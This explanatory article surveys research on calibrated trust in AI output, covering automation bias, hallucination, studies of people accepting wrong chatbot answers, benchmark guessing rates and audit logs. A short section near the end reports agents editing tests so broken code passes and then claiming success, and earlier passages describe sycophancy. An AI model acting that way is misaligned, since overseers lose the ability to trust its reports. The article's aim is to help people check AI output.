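# Calibrated trust in AI outputs: treating machine-generated ideas as hypotheses and catching errors before acting

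## What it means to trust AI output the right amount

Calibrated trust in AI output is confidence that matches how often output of that kind turns out to be right. This has become a practical concern because of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text, code and plans from written requests. Their answers vary a good deal in quality but much less in tone, so readers have to decide each time whether to use an answer, check it or drop it. Psychologists and engineers studied the same decision in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their research.

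### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on, pasting the paragraph, or following the advice. An observer can count acts of reliance but usually has to ask people about their trust.

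People's trust in a tool often doesn't match their use of it. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone with a deadline may use a tool they think poorly of. So a high score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence that people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) concluded from a review of 22 experiments.

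Calibration is an idea from forecasting. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the usual example: if a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 30% of them. Similarly, nine in ten of the AI answers a person holds with 90% confidence should be right. If only seven in ten are, the person trusts AI too much. If nine in ten of the answers they hold with 60% confidence are right, they trust it too little. A single answer can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a wrong answer held with 90% confidence may be the expected one in ten.

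Calibration alone is a fairly weak achievement, though. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and its user is 80% confident in every answer. That user is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. Now suppose 50 of the questions were on well-known matters, where the assistant got 48 right, and 50 were on obscure details, where it got 32 right. A user who is 96% confident in the well-known answers and 64% confident in the obscure ones is just as well calibrated and much better off, because they know which answers most need checking. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows real differences in capability. They also call for functional specificity, which means trusting particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. That is hard with a chatbot, because every kind of request goes into the same text box and nothing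 on the screen shows which tasks it does reliably.

### Two errors

Whether the output is right and whether the user accepts it give four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped. (The last condition matters: someone who already had the correct answer loses nothing by ignoring it.)

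Both ideas go back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described the "misuse" of automation, which meant relying on it too much, and its "disuse", which meant neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is rare enough, even a decent alarm will mostly go off when nothing is wrong, and people eventually ignore it.

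Lee and See addressed both trusting automation too much and trusting it too little, and made "appropriate reliance" the goal. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. This kind of failure is harder to notice because it doesn't cause an accident.

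Under-reliance on AI can be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed economic experiments and found no general tendency toward either error. People rely on AI selectively, depending on the setting. Irlenbusch adds that refusing to use an accurate system is not necessarily an error, because someone may object on principle, for instance if they think a person should make the decision.

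One weakness of the table is that a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will land mostly in the top left cell without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer a stricter idea of appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure it, experimenters record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Disagreements are informative because they show whether a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, or whether one who was right rejects bad advice. When the two answers agree, the result reveals very little about the person's judgement.

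### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka separates it into two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out. A tenant might make an omission error by asking a chatbot for the problems in a lease, getting a list of four, and not looking for others.

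Skitka's first experiment shows both forms and how far trust and reliance can diverge. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed 6 events in 100 and gave a wrong instruction on 6 more. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always correct. Those with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students working without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%.

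Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with about 84 for students without it. A tool can raise a person's overall score while causing errors they would not have made alone, so the score is a poor guide to whether they are using the tool well.

Knowing about automation bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research that predates language models, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

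### How a wrong answer comes to read like a right one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which developers adjust it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. This teaches the model what such writing looks like, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the writing has no labels marking statements as true or false.

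A model learns spelling, grammar and the tone of a confident expert because they follow patterns that recur constantly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and any of the 364 wrong dates makes as good a sentence as the right one. When a model produces a plausible falsehood of this sort, researchers call it a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, express this mathematically by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous. Any language model can sort statements, though imperfectly, if we count as valid the ones to which it assigns a high probability. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a model sorts poorly and must therefore make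 errors in writing too. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear over and over in the training text.

Developers then train the model further to remove such errors, and they connect it to search engines and other tools. Both help. But the usual tests of a model give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. In OpenAI's 2025 results on a test of factual questions, its model o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right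 and 26% wrong, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy despite far fewer wrong answers.

Another influence is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its survey of causes. This encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination could ever disappear, though the answer makes no practical difference to a reader. The same survey cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. In response to such claims, OpenAI says that a model can always decline to answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model that declines also fails to match the truth, though harmlessly.

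As a result, style is no longer evidence of accuracy. Human writers who don't know their subject often reveal it through vagueness or misused terms, but a model's invented details can be as specific as real ones. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three specific answers, all wrong, including a closed-end investment fund and the stock exchange it trades on. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

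### Three kinds of output

How to treat an answer depends a lot on what could show it to be wrong. For example, a physiotherapist might ask an assistant for the exercise dose used in a published trial, a spreadsheet formula to track patients' progress, and an explanation of why some patients recover faster than others.

Anyone can check the exercise dose in minutes by opening the trial report, which exists independently of the AI. The main risk is that nobody does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recalls the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. They would have found that none of the six existed if they had looked up the citations.

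The physiotherapist may not find the formula in any source, but they can test it on five patients whose results they have already worked out by hand. Code and calculations can be tested too. A test checks only the cases it runs, so a program can pass and still have a security hole, but at least the result doesn't depend on how the answer reads.

The explanation of recovery times is harder to check. Suppose the assistant suggests that patients who sleep badly in the first week heal more slowly, and that a sleep diary would identify them. If nobody has studied this, a search will find nothing, whether the idea is good or bad. There is also no test to run yet. The physiotherapist can only judge whether the idea sounds right, and pretraining makes models good at producing text that sounds right. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that over-reliance is harder to detect, and may matter more,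 in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, which have no agreed standard of correctness.

Real answers mix different kinds of claims. A business plan may contain a market figure to look up, a margin to recalculate and a guess about customers that nobody has checked, all in the same tone. It helps to separate these claims before checking them.

### Why a blanket rule fails

With the earlier assistant that gets 80 answers in 100 right, someone who accepts everything takes on 20 wrong answers, while someone who rejects everything avoids those but loses up to 80 good ones. As models improve, accepting everything lets in fewer errors per answer, and rejecting everything discards more good answers. But people also ask better models harder questions, where they are less able to spot a mistake.

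By late 2026 both rules look bad. Language models now prove famous theorems, and they still state false facts with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models factual questions, telling them that a right answer would score one point, declining to answer three-quarters of a point, and a wrong answer nothing. All four guessed wrongly so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question. Someone who dismissed AI because it got a birthday wrong would badly misjudge its ability to prove theorems, but that ability is no reason to believe the next birthday it states. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, while a birthday given in a chat usually comes with no such check.

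People have to judge case by case how far to trust AI output, and the order of the steps matters. It helps to know first how people usually go wrong, and then to estimate how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Users form their own view before reading the answer, because afterwards it is hard to say what they would have thought. If the answer is an exciting new idea, they then ask where the excitement comes from and how often ideas of that kind turn out to be true. Next they treat the idea as a hypothesis, a claim worth testing but not yet worth acting on, and write down the test and the result that would refute it before anyone runs the test. Checks that take little time or money come first, so an expert sees only ideas that have survived them. The decision whether to act comes last and depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the idea now seems to be true.

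## How often people accept wrong answers from AI

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) was the first published direct comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. In its flight-simulator experiment, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Airline pilots did no better in a related simulation, according to *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000). When the warning system gave a false engine-fire warning, nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they could check five other indicators and later wrote that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. In a further experiment, Skitka found that students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events whether they flew alone or in pairs.

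Chatbot users, by contrast, decide when to ask, and the answers usually come with an explanation. Experiments on chatbots therefore have to separate how often people ask from how often they believe the answers.

### Reasoning questions with a rigged assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind at once.

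In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 answered them with a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) beside each question. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and people could submit any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on about half of the questions and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right on the questions where it was correct and 31.5% on those where it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, so both averages include many answers given without it. When they consulted it, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

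The 79.8% acceptance rate makes the harm seem greater than it was. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people already tend to make on that question, so many of those who accepted it would have been wrong anyway. For every 100 questions on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and accepted its answer on about 42, but they got only about 14 fewer right than people working alone. By this estimate, roughly one in three acceptances led to a wrong answer from someone who would otherwise have been right.

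The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, even though half of its answers were wrong. People who had seen more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. The accuracy figures can't show whether someone surrendered in a given case, because a person who thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing would have submitted the same answer as someone who copied it. In both the first and second experiments, people who said they trusted AI more followed it more. Those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but there was no clear link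 in the second.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, they answered 32.6% correctly, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, far more than unhurried people got alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A deadline therefore makes a chatbot's correct answers more valuable but doesn't reduce the harm from its wrong ones.

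Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback made them much better at rejecting the AI's wrong ones. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they looked at, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of the AI.

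Participants received pay and feedback together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. This matters because feedback is hard to get outside a laboratory. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a tax form may not learn that it was wrong until a year later, if ever. Even with both pay and feedback, participants accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers they saw.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

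Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to suspend judgment, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online. They also chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered these questions incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

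In one of the experiments, people suspended judgment on 44% of the questions if they had no AI, and on 3% if they could ask for an AI answer. In the other four, people without AI suspended judgment less often, on 17% to 36% of questions when no money was at stake, but with AI available the share still fell to 6% or less every time. The drop was similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. In that case, suspended judgment fell from 35% to 1%.

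People can reasonably say "I don't know" less often after looking something up. But in the experiment that asked people how sure they were, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from answering only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. People without AI declined 21% of the questions, got 33% right and 46% wrong, and lost an average of 1.3 cents a question. People with AI declined 2%, got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost an average of 6.4 cents a question. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, like the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

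The payments did make people a little more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 of the six questions on average, down from 5.44, and more of their answers were right. In the next experiment the researchers repeated the payment rule beside every question, and suspended judgment rose from 2% to 8% with AI available and from 32% to 41% without it. They had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of the money, but they found no evidence in any of three experiments that it weakened the effect on suspended judgment.

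Participants did not know that the advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that its errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. When the researchers put the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to a good assistant might reasonably have expected good answers. The experiments better support the narrower claim that people did not recognise that a language model might be weak on minor film details, and so became more confident.

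### Whether medical expertise protects people

Most people are unfamiliar with film trivia and trick questions. Physicians should be harder to mislead when making a diagnosis because they know the subject and have practice weighing evidence.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses and the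 reasoning behind them.

The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7), which is a difference adjusted using a statistical model. This kind of model estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects, such as the physicians' experience or the cases they completed.

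Adjustment matters in a small trial because, with only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group stronger than the other. If the stronger physicians land in the group with the planted errors, their skill offsets part of the errors' effect, and the adjusted difference is larger than the raw one. The adjusted difference was also larger for the physicians' first-choice diagnoses, which were right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors. The raw difference was 14.4 percentage points and the adjusted difference was 18.3.

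Both versions probably understate the effect of a single bad recommendation. Half of the recommendations in the group with errors were sound, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the physicians lost nothing on the three cases with sound recommendations, a 14-point loss overall means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with flawed ones.

The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the training may have helped without being enough. (A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.)

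In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians 60 chances to notice an error, whereas a written case with a wrong diagnosis gives them only one. The two experiments included 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to an experimental drug, and 30 were labeled "highly sensitive" and 30 "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

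In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

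The label could easily have seemed correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other, who recovered equally often.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "lowly sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. A typical physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, which made the drug look effective. The only evidence against it came from the roughly seven untreated patients, most of whom also recovered. The "lowly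 sensitive" group offered a fairer comparison, with about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients, and physicians overrated the drug there too.

It isn't clear that AI had much to do with this. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers who were not told that the classification came from an AI. Neither new experiment had a comparison group that got its labels from a human colleague. In the first, physicians who thought the AI more reliable gave the drug no differently from those who thought it less reliable. Any label people receive in advance, from an AI or not, probably affects which evidence they then collect. Participants also had only the label, their own decision and the outcome, without the patient histories that physicians have in practice.

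Experience seems to help, though studies disagree about how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnoses stayed as accurate as before even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the bad advice noticeably more.

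### When deferring makes sense

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate: half the time for Shaw and Nave's participants, in three of six cases for the physicians in Pakistan, and almost always on the film questions. If a person's usual assistant is right nine times in ten, accepting its answers without much thought could be a sensible habit that looks foolish only because the experiments included so many wrong answers. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

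To see how much this objection matters, suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates Shaw and Nave observed.

| | Accepting everything | Rates in the first experiment | Rates with pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 834 | 830 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 80 | 58 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 66 | 70 |
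| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 20 | 42 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

At the rates from the first experiment, 8.7% of the answers people accept are still wrong, compared with 10% with no scrutiny. People reject 66 right answers to stop 20 wrong ones. Rejecting all 86 would improve accuracy only if the answers people replaced them with were right more than about three-quarters of the time, and Shaw and Nave's participants got 45.8% right on their own.

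Even with the rigged chatbot, people did slightly better than those working alone, getting about 51% of the questions right when averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people used it in the same way, they would get about 67% right, well above what they managed alone but far below the 90% they could get by copying every answer. At that accuracy, they would lose more correct answers by not consulting the chatbot or by rejecting its correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

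So the objection is correct about the average, and these experiments are not a case against using AI. But it does not explain why people accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones (79.8% versus 92.7%). Someone who defers because the AI is usually right would still want to reject its wrong answers, so the small gap suggests that people could seldom tell which those were. This matters much more when they ask about drug doses, where a wrong answer could kill someone, than when they ask for restaurant recommendations.

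The 90% is also an assumption, and it is much too high for some kinds of question. In OpenAI's own test of factual questions, its o4-mini model got 75% of the answers wrong, and nobody had planted those errors. A person who asks a chatbot for obscure facts could see as many mistakes as Shaw and Nave's participants did.

There is less evidence on errors that nobody planted. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That is far below 79.8%, possibly because clinicians can read the recording themselves. The laboratory rates are not reliable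 forecasts for everyday use. They could be too high, or they could be too low because people find rare errors harder to spot.

### Good advice that people ignore

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the classic experiments on under-reliance. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and were paid according to how accurate their chosen forecasts were. In one task, the forecasts were of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

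This seems to contradict Shaw and Nave, whose participants kept using a chatbot that failed repeatedly. That may be partly because most of them got no feedback and so never learned that it had failed. Those who did get feedback accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants could also decide whether to rely on the chatbot for each question, whereas Dietvorst's typically had to choose one forecaster for the whole task, so they could avoid a system's mistakes only by giving up its good answers too.

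Physicians can also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the available benefit. Some may have rejected good suggestions, but others may have asked the model narrower questions than the researchers did, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which happened.

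Ignoring newer systems may do more harm than ignoring older ones. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system starts from a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

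If the results are taken at face value, a generalist who ignored the system on the difficult cases would get about 47 fewer diagnoses right in every 100. This is an inference, because the study compared the system with physicians working separately and did not observe physicians deciding whether to take its advice. The comparison also somewhat overstates the system's advantage. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the study included neither. All the consultations were written simulations. When a case file lacked the result of a test that the system requested, the software could make one up, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, and the emergency cases included only patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when physicians follow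 the system.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems older than today's chatbots.

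People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI.

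## Estimating how reliable an AI is on your task

People who are good at a task can often judge an AI's answer by reading it. Everyone else needs to know roughly how often the AI is right on similar questions. At first, they have only the figures that developers and testing firms publish. These figures help people choose between models but are a weak basis for trust, because the test questions rarely resemble a particular person's work.

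### What a high score leaves out

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When models got credit only for being right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

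Chance alone could produce much of that drop. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, four answers will all be right 89% of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885), and twenty will all be right only 54% of the time. A report that relies on twenty answers would therefore have a 46% chance of containing at least one error, despite the nearly perfect single-try score.

The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Results will probably be worse than the average suggests for someone who pastes in photographs of charts, and better for someone who pastes in text.

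Scores also depend on how testers pick their questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so their exam is harder than an unfiltered one would be. Other tests lean towards subjects that few people need. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of specialist knowledge, and the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* points out that the exam's scores are almost no help in choosing a model for customer service.

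### How often models guess

Some tests measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI model comparison firm Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. In October and November 2026, the firm's "hallucination rate" for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

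The firm calculates this rate, which would be better named a "guessing rate", by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, whether it answered wrongly, gave a partial answer or declined. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 of every 100 questions it did not answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

Calculating the share of all questions a model got wrong also requires its accuracy. A model with accuracy *a* and guessing rate *h* gets *h* × (1 − *a*) of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so accuracy can be calculated from the two published figures: *a* = (score + *h*) / (1 + *h*). Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%.

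| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Partial answer or declined | 37 | 17 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 21% |

A guessing rate of 50% corresponded to 17 wrong answers in 100 questions. Opus also got about seven more questions right than Carbon. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who will check every answer anyway might prefer Opus.

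Even these error rates are hard to apply to everyday use. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, which raises error rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models also answer the 3,000 questions without tools, whereas many people use a chatbot that can search the web.

People also mean different things by a hallucination rate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, but Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed this to 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51% on its own test. OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis's come from different tests and needn't conflict, but a reader who saw only one source would get a very different impression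 of the model than a reader who saw only the other.

### Agents that cheat

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, can also go wrong by cheating. For instance, an agent might alter a test so that its faulty program passes, then report that the program works. Evaluating the model on a set of factual questions can't detect this, because the model has nothing to alter.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about it pursuing whatever an automated grader will reward instead of what they wanted. His warning is a general impression, so it doesn't show how often the model does this.

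Anyone judging an agent's work needs a check that the agent could not have edited. A message that all tests passed is not such a check, because it is part of the output under review.

### Keeping a log of checked answers

The University of Sydney article advises people to create their own tests based on the work they need done. One simple way is to keep a log. For example, a grants officer might use an assistant to find the deadline, budget limit and eligibility rules in funding documents. For some of the answers, the officer looks up the correct answer in the document and records whether the assistant was right.

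Using an assistant for a long time is a poor substitute for checking its outputs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK participants 15 predictions each from an AI that classifies skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. Their ratings did not become better calibrated over the course of the study, probably because nobody told them which predictions were right.

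The same experiment tested five introductions to the system. One warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a good deal. Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and it affected people's ratings of individual predictions but not their trust in the system as a whole. Which 15 cases people saw mattered considerably more than the introduction. A developer's list of limitations is therefore useful mostly for deciding which answers to audit.

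If the officer checks only the answers that look odd, the error rate in the log will be too high, and if they check only the easy ones, it will probably be too low. Picking every fifth answer, or rolling a die, avoids both problems. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as an error, such as anything that would have changed the application. The log should include answers the officer rejected, since otherwise they won't learn how many of those were right.

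Suppose the officer audits 40 answers and finds 2 errors. The raw error rate is 5%, but another 40 answers might contain no errors or five. A beta-binomial update turns the counts into an estimate with a range around it. It starts from a beta distribution, a curve set by two numbers that describes how plausible each error rate is. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Each error adds one to the first number and each correct answer adds one to the second, so 2 errors and 38 correct answers turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(3, 39).

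The mean of that distribution is 3 / (3 + 39), or 7.1%, and its middle 95% runs from 1.5% to 16.5%. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 39) and BETA.INV(0.975, 3, 39) return the two ends.) The true error rate could easily be one in fifty or one in seven. Ten errors in 200 answers is the same raw rate, but it would narrow the range to roughly 3% to 9%.

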